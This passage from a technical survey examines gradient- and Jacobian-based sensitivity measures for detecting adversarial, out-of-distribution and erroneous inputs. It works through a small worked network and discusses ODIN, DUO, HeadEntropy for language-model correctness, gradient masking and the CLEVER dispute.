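Tramèr also proved the converse by building a detector from a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The detector rejects any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of a point that the classifier labels differently. This is the near-boundary argument with exact distances instead of gradients. In the small network, a detector that rejects everything within 0.39 of the boundary still accepts $A$, which is 0.4 away. An attacker must then move $A$ by more than 0.79 to get a wrong label accepted, nearly twice as far as without the detector.

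But the detector accepts only normal inputs farther than $\varepsilon/2$ from the boundary. Large logit margins can be enough for a gradient score to work against an uninformed attacker who makes minimal changes. Guaranteeing detection against an informed attacker in this way requires normal inputs to really be far from the boundary, and the classifier would already be robust on those inputs.

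## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and likely errors by sensitivity

Out-of-distribution inputs and ordinary errors usually do not come from an attacker trying to evade detection, so a detector needs only a consistent difference in sensitivity between these inputs and normal ones. Many researchers expect a network to be less sensitive near its training data than away from it. Experiments support this at moderate distances, but far enough from the data, a ReLU network's output probabilities provably stop responding to small changes in the input.

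### Sensitivity on and off the training data

Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer digit classifier 128 times from different starting weights and measured its sensitivity along closed paths through the space of images. They rescaled every digit image to the same vector length, $\sqrt{784} = 28$. Some paths were random ellipses, which almost certainly never come near a real digit, although their points have about the same length as one. Other ellipses passed through three training digits, either all from one class or each from a different class. Halfway between two of these digits, the image on the ellipse is two thirds of each added together, minus one third of the third digit, so it rarely looks natural.

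At each point they computed the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian, which reflects the average response to small random noise. They also counted how often the path entered a new linear piece of the network, by recording which ReLU units were active at about a million points along the path and counting the changes between neighbouring points.

Both measures dropped sharply near the three training digits and stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. The network was also less stable between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class. Training makes a network very confident on its training images, and this confidence alone shrinks the probability Jacobian. Confidence cannot fully explain the drops, however, because the count of changes also fell and does not involve the softmax.

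This is good evidence about the average network, but it does not test a detector. The low points were at training images, which the networks had learned to classify perfectly. A detector must distinguish new normal images from unfamiliar ones, and Novak and colleagues did not measure how well either quantity separates the two.

### What happens far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved a result that points the other way in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $t$. A unit in the first hidden layer receives $t\,(w \cdot x) + b$, and once $t$ is large enough, the sign of this number stops changing. The outputs of the first layer then change linearly with $t$, so the same reasoning applies to the second layer and to each layer after it. Beyond some value of $t$, the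 set of active units is fixed and every logit has the form

$$z_i(tx) = s_i\, t + r_i$$

If one class has a larger slope $s_i$ than all the others, its lead grows in proportion to $t$ and its probability approaches 1. The probability Jacobian is $\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) J_z$. Its first factor goes to zero as the network becomes certain, while $J_z$ stays constant, so the whole product vanishes. Multiples of the point $A = (2, 1)$ in the small network show how quickly this happens:

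| Point | Logit margin | Norm of logit Jacobian | Norm of probability Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (2, 1)$ | 2 | 5 | 0.742 |
| $(4, 2)$ | 4 | 5 | 0.125 |
| $(10, 5)$ | 10 | 5 | 0.00032 |
| $(20, 10)$ | 20 | 5 | 0.000000015 |

The theorem assumes that no two logits have the same gradient on any linear piece. The small network violates this where neither input is positive. Both logits are zero there, so the probabilities stay at one half no matter how far the input is from the origin. The logit Jacobian is also zero there, which makes the probability Jacobian zero.

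The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Novak and colleagues compared inputs of similar length that pointed in different directions, while the proof is about lengthening an input without changing its direction. The networks Novak and colleagues used had no biases, so multiplying an input by $t$ multiplied every logit by $t$. Even if a random image on one of their ellipses had a large probability Jacobian, multiplying the image by a big enough number would therefore almost always make the Jacobian tiny.

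A detector that flags large probability Jacobians would not flag an extreme input value. This matters less for photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training images. Even within that limit, networks can be overconfident, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found with random noise. The size of a payment or the reading from a faulty sensor may have no such limit, so it makes sense to check separately that each input value is within the range seen in training.

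### Confident errors and uncertain ones

Novak and colleagues also examined whether the norm can identify individual errors. Using networks that had fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, they compared the norm of the probability Jacobian with the loss at the true label for each of 1,000 test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

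Both observations follow from the factor $p(1 - p)$ in the formula linking the norm to the loss, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes and a constant gradient for the logit gap, the norm is the same whether $p$ is 10% or 90%, although the network is wrong in the first case and right in the second. In this case, a high norm shows only that the network is uncertain, and uncertain predictions are wrong more often.

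With more classes, errors with nearly the same probability for the correct class can have very different Jacobian norms. Suppose that ten logit gradients are mutually perpendicular, each with length $g$, and that the correct class has almost no probability. If the other nine classes share the probability equally, the norm is about $0.31g$. If one wrong class has 99.99% and another has 0.01%, the norm is about $0.0002g$. The score therefore misses the confident mistake, which is probably the more harmful of the two because nothing in the output suggests a problem.

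Novak and colleagues suggested using the Jacobian norm to estimate confidence or to choose which images people should label next. They did not compare it with the highest softmax probability, which separates errors from correct answers well on MNIST and requires no extra computation. Their stronger result was that, across thousands of networks that fitted their training data, a higher average norm on test images correlated with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. The average norm can help someone choose between two networks, even though the norm is unreliable for judging a single prediction.

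### Moving the input before scoring it

ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses the input gradient to alter the image and then scores the altered copy. It first divides the logits by a large number $T$, the temperature, which keeps the softmax from saturating. If $a$ is the predicted class and $p_a(x; T)$ its probability after this division, ODIN then takes a small step that makes the prediction more confident:

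$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_a(x; T)\right)$$

This step is Goodfellow's attack in reverse, applied to the predicted label. It is meant to raise the network's confidence on normal images more than on unfamiliar ones. The detector then flags inputs with a low score $p_a(\tilde{x}; T)$.

At a high temperature, one can work out what the score measures. Since $e^{z/T} \approx 1 + z/T$, the probability $p_a(x; T)$ is approximately $\frac{1}{c}\left(1 + (z_a - \bar{z})/T\right)$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the $c$ logits. ODIN therefore ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average. To first order, the step adds $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the ranking depends on

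$$(z_a - \bar{z})(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x (z_a - \bar{z})(x)\|_1$$

At $A$ the top logit is 1 above the average, the gradient is $(1.5, -2)$, and a step with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ raises this difference from 1 to 1.35. At $(20, 10)$ the difference after the step is 10.35, so ODIN scores this distant point as much more normal than $A$.

The formula also shows that ODIN treats a large input gradient as a sign of a normal image, whereas a detector based on the probability Jacobian treats it as suspicious. Both can be right, because a classifier's logits may change steeply near its training data, where it has learned to tell the classes apart, while its probabilities barely change because they are close to 0 or 1.

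*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) compared ODIN with other detectors on a large convolutional classifier. The table gives averages over six collections of out-of-distribution images, with detection rates measured at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, detection rate | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.925 | 51% | 0.744 | 20% |
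| ODIN | 0.937 | 75% | 0.845 | 42% |
| Energy score | 0.946 | 73% | 0.812 | 32% |
| Distance to similar training images | 0.967 | 83% | 0.887 | 58% |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | 0.980 | 92% | 0.936 | 77% |

ODIN was far better than the softmax baseline at a 5% false-alarm rate. But the energy score did about as well as ODIN on CIFAR-10 using only the logits, while ODIN needs an input gradient and a second run of the network. These results do not show whether ODIN's input perturbation is worth the extra computation, because they include it only in combination with temperature scaling.

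Gu and colleagues' own method changes the values in a hidden layer instead of the image. It computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to these values and sets the 5% with the largest gradients to zero. It then uses the Jacobian to estimate the new logits without rerunning the later layers, and calculates the energy score from them. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar image often owes its high logit to a few features that happen to match the class, while many features contribute to a normal image's logit.

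The method's motivating example is a plot of CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers, in which the house numbers have large gradients pointing in many directions. The plot is hard to interpret because it uses the last block of a ResNet-50. In a standard ResNet-50, the gradient of a logit with respect to that block's output depends only on the class, as with AdvCheck's hidden layer. The method could still work well in that case, since removing the most heavily weighted features is a reasonable test of how many features support an image's classification. But the test would have little to do with sensitivity at the particular input.

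### Reconstruction error and why it can mislead

Another approach is to model the normal images themselves with a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from images. To test an image, one adds noise to it, lets the model remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original. The model should reconstruct normal images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains why this expectation can fail and adds a measure of sensitivity to correct for it.

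The ideal denoiser outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. Let $D_p$ be the ideal denoiser for normal images and $D_q$ the ideal one for the unfamiliar images. Write $\mathbb{E}_p$ and $\mathbb{E}_q$ for averages over the two kinds of image and over the noise. The detector has only $D_p$. Its average error on unfamiliar images minus its average error on normal ones is

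$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_q\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x - D_p\|^2\Big) + \mathbb{E}_q\|D_p - D_q\|^2$$

This follows from writing $x - D_p$ as $(x - D_q) + (D_q - D_p)$ and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because $D_q$ is the average of the possible originals. The last term is the penalty for using the wrong denoiser and is never negative. The bracket is the difference in how hard the unfamiliar and normal images are to denoise with the right denoiser for each. If the unfamiliar images are much easier, the bracket can be negative enough to outweigh the penalty, and the detector then ranks them as more normal than the normal images.

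Javid and colleagues measured these terms for house numbers, using models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage. With reconstruction error alone, the AUROC was 0.15 for the CIFAR-10 model and 0.12 for the CIFAR-100 model, so the detector ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

A one-dimensional example shows why sensitivity can still help. Suppose that normal inputs are always $-1$ or $1$, with equal probability, and that the unfamiliar input is 0. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input, and the ideal denoiser for normal data maps the noisy value $y$ to $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. When there is a lot of noise, the denoiser cannot distinguish $-1$ from $1$, so its output is close to 0. It therefore reconstructs the unfamiliar input very well and the normal inputs poorly. Javid and colleagues prove a more general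 version, in which normal data lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data lie halfway between them.

The derivative of the denoiser's output equals the variance of the possible originals divided by $\sigma^2$. This variance is greatest when $y$ is near 0, where $-1$ and $1$ are equally plausible, and the unfamiliar input produces noisy values near 0 more often. Its average slope is therefore higher:

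| Noise $\sigma$ | Error, normal | Error, unfamiliar | Slope, normal | Slope, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.46 |

Reconstruction error gives the wrong order at the two higher noise levels, while the slope gives the right order at all noise levels. But at $\sigma = 2$ the slopes are almost equal, because the noise hides most of the information about the input. DUO therefore measures sensitivity only at low and moderate noise levels.

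### How DUO works and how well it detects

DUO measures sensitivity at a hidden layer $\phi$ of the denoiser, since later layers can cancel the response before it reaches the output. At each noise level, it draws 32 random directions of length 1 and calculates a central difference of $\phi$ along each, with a step of $\delta = 0.1$ either way from the noisy image. The 32 responses form the rows of a matrix $R$, and the score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of $RR^\top$. The sum of all 32 eigenvalues estimates the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm, up to a constant factor. Using this sum as the score reduced the average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.862, so the few strongest response directions were more informative than the total. Halving $\delta$ or increasing it by half made almost no difference.

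The remaining choices use 500 normal images and no unfamiliar ones:

1. To choose the layer, DUO rotates the images and turns them upside down, then picks the layer whose sensitivity best separates these copies from the originals.
2. From five candidate noise levels, it keeps the three at which sensitivity varies least between normal images, relative to its average.
3. It rescales the reconstruction error and the sensitivity so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images.
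4. It adds the two with weights $\gamma$ and $1 - \gamma$. The formula for $\gamma$ uses the correlation between the two scores on normal images and how much each one shifts on the rotated and flipped copies.

Rotated images are a convenient substitute for unfamiliar ones, but they work only if normal images have a usual orientation. A rotated cell under a microscope may look normal, in which case rotation would give this procedure little useful information.

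Javid and colleagues tested the detector on four datasets, using each in turn as the normal data and the other three as unfamiliar data. One of them, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The table gives AUROCs for some of the 12 combinations and the average over all 12.

| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Reconstruction alone | Sensitivity alone | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
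| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

The best previous method, EigenScore, averaged 0.838. DUO's gain over sensitivity alone came largely from the three tests with house numbers as the normal data, where reconstruction error worked almost perfectly. DUO did badly on faces when CIFAR-100 was the normal data. Sensitivity was at chance on that test, and the formula for $\gamma$ gave sensitivity about two thirds of the weight. An earlier detector, DiffPath, had an AUROC of 0.887 on the same test.

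When Javid and colleagues chose the layer and noise levels using one set of unfamiliar images, the average rose to 0.920. On larger photographs of faces, with animал and microscope images as the unfamiliar data, DUO averaged 0.999 and the next best method averaged 0.826.

DUO runs the network 197 times per image, with 192 runs for sensitivity (32 directions, two steps each, at three noise levels) and five for reconstruction. This took 0.28 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, compared with 9.48 seconds for EigenScore. DUO is still slower than detectors that use a classifier's last layer, such as fDBD, which took about half a millisecond in its own paper's test.

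DUO scores inputs with a generative diffusion model, not a classifier. Its results show that sensitivity inside a denoiser can reveal unfamiliar images, but they are not evidence that a classifier's Jacobian would do the same. DUO also cannot be used to predict whether a particular classifier will get an image wrong, because it does not use that classifier's predictions. Using DUO alongside a classifier requires training or obtaining a diffusion model for the same data. Javid and colleagues compared DUO only with other generative detectors.

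### Attention patterns and wrong answers from language models

The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which turns logit gradients into probability gradients, also appears in the many attention heads of a language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), an attention head scores the tokens up to that point and applies a softmax to get weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) used the sensitivity of these weights to predict whether a model's answer is right.

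If $p$ now stands for a head's attention weights, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is the Jacobian of the weights with respect to the scores. Its trace is

$$\sum_i p_i(1 - p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The trace is close to zero when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token and close to one when it spreads the weight over many. It is 0.06 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.75 for four equal weights. The method, HeadEntropy, averages the trace over tokens and heads and treats a high average as a sign of a wrong answer. It needs no gradient calculation because the model already computes the attention weights when generating its answer. The method adds less than 1% to the computation.

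Ostmeier and colleagues reason that further training would barely change the attention of heads that already carry well-learned associations. To test this, they followed a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, through five stages of training, using 1,000 trivia questions with their correct answers. Between stages, the trace fell more on the tenth of questions where the model improved most than on the middle 80%. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trace also describes only how attention responds to changes in its own scores. The effect of further training on a head also depends on the gradient that reaches it, which the method does not measure. Ostmeier and colleagues therefore call the connection with training a motivation for the score.

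The experiments used five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia (TriviaQA), multi-step questions about supplied passages (HotpotQA), medical exam questions (MedMCQA), fact-checking (FEVER) and mathematics (MATH). None of the scores in the table requires training on labelled answers.

| Score | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average AUROC |
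|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Attention score from LLM-Check | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Certainty stated by the model | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| Average of the hidden states | 0.579 | 0.516 | 0.601 | 0.575 | 0.712 | 0.597 |
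| Attention to supplied versus generated text | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 |
| Information flow between layers (ICR) | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.474 | 0.491 |

HeadEntropy had the highest average AUROC and came first or second on every dataset, but its average of 0.736 is modest. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 23% of the wrong answers while wrongly flagging 5% of the right ones. HeadEntropy was the best of these scores on the three Qwen3 models, but the entropy of the token probabilities was better on Llama, and ICR was better on Gemma.

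Labelled answers help considerably if they come from the same dataset. A simple classifier trained on the separate values for each head had an average AUROC of 0.867, about the same as one trained on the model's hidden states (0.868). When Ostmeier and colleagues applied the head-based classifier to a different dataset, it did no better than the plain average over heads. They report that the hidden-state classifier also had an AUROC of about 0.74 after such a change, but elsewhere in the paper they say that it lost 0.299, which would leave it at about 0.57. The paper therefore leaves unclear whether HeadEntropy matches a hidden-state classifier on unfamiliar questions or clearly beats it.

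## When the gradient misstates a classifier's sensitivity

Two classifiers can agree on the label of every input and still have very different gradients. The table below lists changes to the small network that alter none of its labels. The figures are for the point $A = (2, 1)$.

| Change | Norm of logit Jacobian | Norm of probability Jacobian | Linearised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.742 | 0.4 |
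| Multiply both logits by 10 | 50 | 0.00000015 | 0.4 |
| Add $100x_1$ to both logits | 143.6 | 0.742 | 0.4 |
| Measure $x_2$ in units 1,000 times smaller | 3.0 | 0.445 | 0.667 |

The linearised distance stays the same under the first two changes because it divides the gap between two logits by the gradient of that gap. Every column changes under at least one of the three.

### Rescaling the logits

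Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the norm of the logit Jacobian tenfold but divides the norm of the probability Jacobian by about five million, because the logit margin at $A$ grows from 2 to 20, where the softmax is almost flat. Dividing the logits by 10 also lowers the probability Jacobian's norm, to 0.175, because the logits then change only a tenth as much with the input.

The multiplication changes the scores of different inputs by different factors, so rescaling a detector's threshold does not compensate for it. At $C = (0.5, -1)$ the logits are $(1.5, 0)$, and the norm of the probability Jacobian is 0.63, below the 0.74 at $A$. After the multiplication it is 0.000013, about 90 times the value at $A$. This reverses the ranking of the two points, so a detector's AUROC can change although the classifier's decisions have not. Training tends to enlarge the logits in this way, since a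 network that already classifies its training data correctly can reduce its loss further by doing so.

Very large margins also cause rounding errors. With the enlarged logits, the loss gradient at $A$ should be about $(-6.2, 8.2) \times 10^{-8}$. But in 32-bit arithmetic $p_1$ rounds to exactly 1, so $p_1 - 1$ becomes zero and $z_1$ contributes nothing. The computed gradient is $(0, 8.2) \times 10^{-8}$, which points in the wrong direction. If the logits were 60 times their original size, the computed gradient would be zero.

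Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, ran into this problem with classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot. Standard gradient attacks failed on their three convolutional networks. Some images kept their labels even when the attack could change the pixels without limit. An attacker with no limit can turn any image into any other, so the fault had to lie in the attack. The software was reporting gradients of zero because of numerical instability. Nobody had added a defence to these networks, and Mahmood and colleagues believe that all earlier examples of the problem came from defences. They overcame it by following the gradient of a logit difference. (They tested common types of network and do not claim that any voting machine uses them.)

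Another remedy is to rescale the logits before computing the loss. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divide them by the logit margin $m$, multiply them by a constant $t$, and treat the combined factor $t/m$ as fixed when differentiating. For two classes, the length of the loss gradient at the predicted label is then

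$$\frac{t}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^t}\,\|\nabla m\| = \frac{t}{1 + e^t} \cdot \frac{1}{d_{\text{lin}}}$$

The length of the rescaled loss gradient is therefore a constant divided by the linearised distance. With $t = 1$, the length at $A$ is 0.67, whether or not the logits are multiplied by 10. An earlier version of the method used $t = 1$ because it worked well in practice. The 2025 paper instead chooses $t$ to minimise the worst relative rounding error. For two classes and an attack that has not yet succeeded, this means maximising $t/(1+e^t)$, which gives $t \approx 1.28$. The constant rises only from 0.269 to 0.278, so the choice of $t$ matters little in this case. The paper reports that attacks using the rescaled loss were stronger than attacks using four other loss functions on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

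*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying a classifier's logits by a new random number at each query, to mislead attackers who estimate gradients from a service's outputs. Suppose the factor is 1 for a query at $A$ and 1.1 for a second query after a step of 0.01 along $(4, 3)$. The true probabilities do not change in this direction, but the reported $p_1$ rises from 0.881 to 0.900. The attacker would estimate a rate of change of 1.9, nearly four times the true rate in the steepest direction, although the label stays the same. The classifier's owner can still compute correct gradients from the logits before the random scaling, so the method need not interfere with the owner's detector.

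### Adding the same function to every logit

The second change in the table adds $100x_1$ to both logits. The logit Jacobian becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 103 & 0 \\ 100 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its norm rises from 5 to 143.6, although no probability changes anywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this works with any function $g(x)$. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient, so one can give a single logit any gradient at all without affecting the classifier's decisions. The loss gradient, $J_z^\top (p - e_y)$, does not change, because the entries of $p - e_y$ sum to zero and the copies of $\nabla g$ cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

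Measured changes in the logits have the same weakness. Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 at $A$ changes the original logits by $(0.3, 0)$ and the altered ones by $(10.3, 10)$. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise that tests that change pixels should measure the change in the probabilities or the accuracy rather than in the logits. The alteration also raises the energy score at $A$ from 6.1 to 206.1.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem on VGG19, a convolutional ImageNet classifier. It altered the network so that its logits changed but its probabilities did not, then drew heatmaps of the parts of an image that had influenced the decision. Heatmaps based on the logits were badly distorted and tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class. Those based on the probabilities were unchanged. A companion paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax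 Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), notes that two training runs could in principle produce networks that differ in this way by accident. The VGG19 experiment involved deliberate tampering, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary networks.

In ordinary networks, logit gradients do seem to carry information, and Srinivas and Fleuret offered an explanation. If one treats $e^{z_i(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density for images of class $i$, then $\nabla z_i$ is the gradient of the log-density. Logit gradients would then be informative to the extent that this density resembles that of real images. To test this, they trained CIFAR-100 classifiers to make the resemblance closer or weaker, then generated images by following each network's logit gradients. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from an ordinary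 network, 73% from one trained to make the resemblance closer, and 16% from one trained to make it weaker. Training with a simple penalty on the gradient norm gave 80%, which they could not explain.

The part that all logits share may therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs, even though it doesn't affect which label the network chooses. But ordinary training does nothing to make it reliable. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones.

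One can measure only what affects decisions by subtracting the average logit from every logit before differentiating. At $A$, the resulting Jacobian has rows $(1.5, -2)$ and $(-1.5, 2)$ and norm 3.5, with or without the added $100x_1$. Adding the same term to every logit also leaves gradients of logit differences unchanged, including the one in the linearised distance.

None of these remedies helps if the logit gap contains fine ripples. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapidly varying sine wave to the loss can greatly change its gradient. In the small network, adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ to $z_1$ changes the logit gap by at most 0.001 and leaves the true distance from $A$ to the boundary at 0.400. But the slope of $z_1$ at $A$ rises from 3 to about 11, and the linearised distance falls to 0.17. The sine wave would barely affect output differences over a step of 0.1, which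 is one reason to check a gradient against them.

### Inactive units and gradient masking

A gradient can also fail to reflect sensitivity that begins a short distance away, as at $B = (2, -0.1)$, where the second hidden unit is inactive. The same happens at $(2, -0.5)$. The derivative of the logit gap with respect to $x_2$ is zero there and the linearised distance is again 2, but the nearest boundary point, $(1.04, 0.78)$, is only 1.6 away.

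For networks with smooth activation functions, one can allow for this by limiting the curvature. Weng and colleagues, who devised the CLEVER score, derived such a guarantee in their 2018 follow-up paper. If $\gamma$ is the logit gap, $b$ the length of its gradient at the input, and $a$ the largest curvature of the gap within a distance $R$, then the label cannot change within

$$\min\left\{\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a},\; R\right\}$$

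As $a$ goes to zero, the first expression approaches the linearised distance $\gamma / b$. Weng and colleagues had to estimate $a$ for real networks from random samples, so the result is again only an estimate of a guarantee. On a CIFAR classifier, this estimate was higher than the ordinary CLEVER score for 82% of images when the target was the second-highest class, but for only 24% with a random target class.

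In the extreme case, called gradient masking, the gradient gives almost no sign that the label is easy to change. Causes include the rounding errors in the ballot classifiers and training that teaches a network to resist one kind of attack. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a network, trained on partly masked inputs, that strongly resisted attacks following the cross-entropy gradient but had close to zero accuracy against an attack that follows a ratio of logit differences. The loss gradient would have been a seriously misleading measure of this network's sensitivity.

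*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree and that researchers need a metric for it. Without one, they have to design a new attack for each suspicious network, which takes time and skill. Mahmood and colleagues noticed a simple warning sign, which is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. For a single input, one can compare the output changes the Jacobian predicts with the measured changes at several step sizes.

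### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER estimates how far an input is from the decision boundary by sampling gradients around it and dividing the logit gap by an estimate of the largest. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that masked gradients would make the result much too high. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a network, rounding each input coordinate up to a multiple of $1/255$:

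$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil 255x \rceil}{255}$$

Ordinary images already have 256 brightness levels, so the rounding hardly affects what the network does. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. With this staircase added to the small network, the true distance from $A$ to the boundary stays within 0.01 of 0.4. Every gradient CLEVER samples would be zero, however, so it would return its highest possible score, the sampling radius.

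CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the theory and can be so narrow that random samples almost never land on it. For a classifier of 784-pixel images, with about half a million images sampled per rival class, each ramp would have to take up less than one part in 40 billion of its step for the samples to have a 99% chance of missing every ramp. If the ramps were much wider, the samples would land on many of them and the score would be too low, which is safer than a score that is too high.

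Goodfellow's second argument, which doesn't depend on ramps, is that a computer rounds every number, so any function it calculates is either constant or changes in jumps, and CLEVER's assumptions never hold exactly. Units with an S-shaped activation function can also become so saturated that their gradients round to zero, which has much the same effect as the staircase. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the calculation has failed.

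Weng and colleagues gave three replies. First, CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. Second, it samples gradients at many points, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients. Third, they intended CLEVER for people who know how the network works, and those people can remove a staircase from the gradient calculation. They can do this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the network normally but treats the staircase as the identity function when computing the gradient, since $h(x) \approx x$.

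They tested it on an ImageNet classifier with two transformations that mask gradients: reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and compressing the image as a JPEG. The table gives average scores for 100 images and three choices of target class.

| | Second-highest class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, no transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| CLEVER, 3 bits per channel | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
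| CLEVER, JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Change needed by an attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The transformations did not raise the scores, so the correction worked in these cases, and the average scores stayed below the changes that the attack needed. The correction deals with the staircase example if the user knows about the staircase. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew what caused the masking and could remove it. His complaint about silent failures still applies, because the user has to make the correction by hand, and saturated hidden units are harder to notice than a compression step. The ballot classifiers show that masking can arise unintentionally, although working with logits would probably have been enough there.

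### Units and preprocessing

The last change in the table keeps the same network but measures $x_2$ in units 1,000 times smaller, such as millimetres instead of metres. The derivative of $z_2$ falls from 4 to 0.004, so $x_2$ seems to have almost no influence. At $A$, the norm of the probability Jacobian falls from 0.742 to 0.445. At $C$, where only $x_1$ matters, it stays at 0.63, so this change also reverses the order of the two points. The linearised distance also becomes unreliable, because the length of a move now combines two different units.

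Changing the units of every input in the same way is less of a problem. Converting pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 255 divides all the input gradients by 255 and does not change their ranking. Adding a constant to all the inputs does not affect the gradient either, as *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed with two equivalent digit classifiers, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and one for values from $-1$ to 0. But many image classifiers first divide each colour channel by its own standard deviation, so the gradient with respect to the original pixels differs from the gradient with respect to the scaled ones.

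Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, designed a measure that does not depend on units. Let $f$ be a quantity of interest, such as the loss, and let

$$G = \sum_y p_y\, \nabla_x \log p_y\, \nabla_x \log p_y^\top$$

This is the Fisher information with respect to the input instead of the weights. The influence measure is

$$\mathrm{FI} = \max_h \frac{(h \cdot \nabla_x f)^2}{h^\top G\, h} = \nabla_x f^\top\, G^\dagger\, \nabla_x f$$

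where $h$ ranges over all directions that change the probabilities and $G^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. The numerator is the squared rate at which $f$ changes along $h$, and the denominator reflects how fast the whole set of probabilities changes. For any physical change to the input, both are the same in metres and millimetres, so the maximum is too. The definition also works for changes to the weights, which lets one compare layers whose weights have very different sizes.

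The invariance has a high price, however, when $f$ is the loss $-\log p_y$. Let $s_i$ be the rate at which $\log p_i$ changes along $h$. Since the probabilities must keep summing to one, $\sum_i p_i s_i = 0$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac{s_y^2}{\sum_i p_i s_i^2} \le \frac{1 - p_y}{p_y}$$

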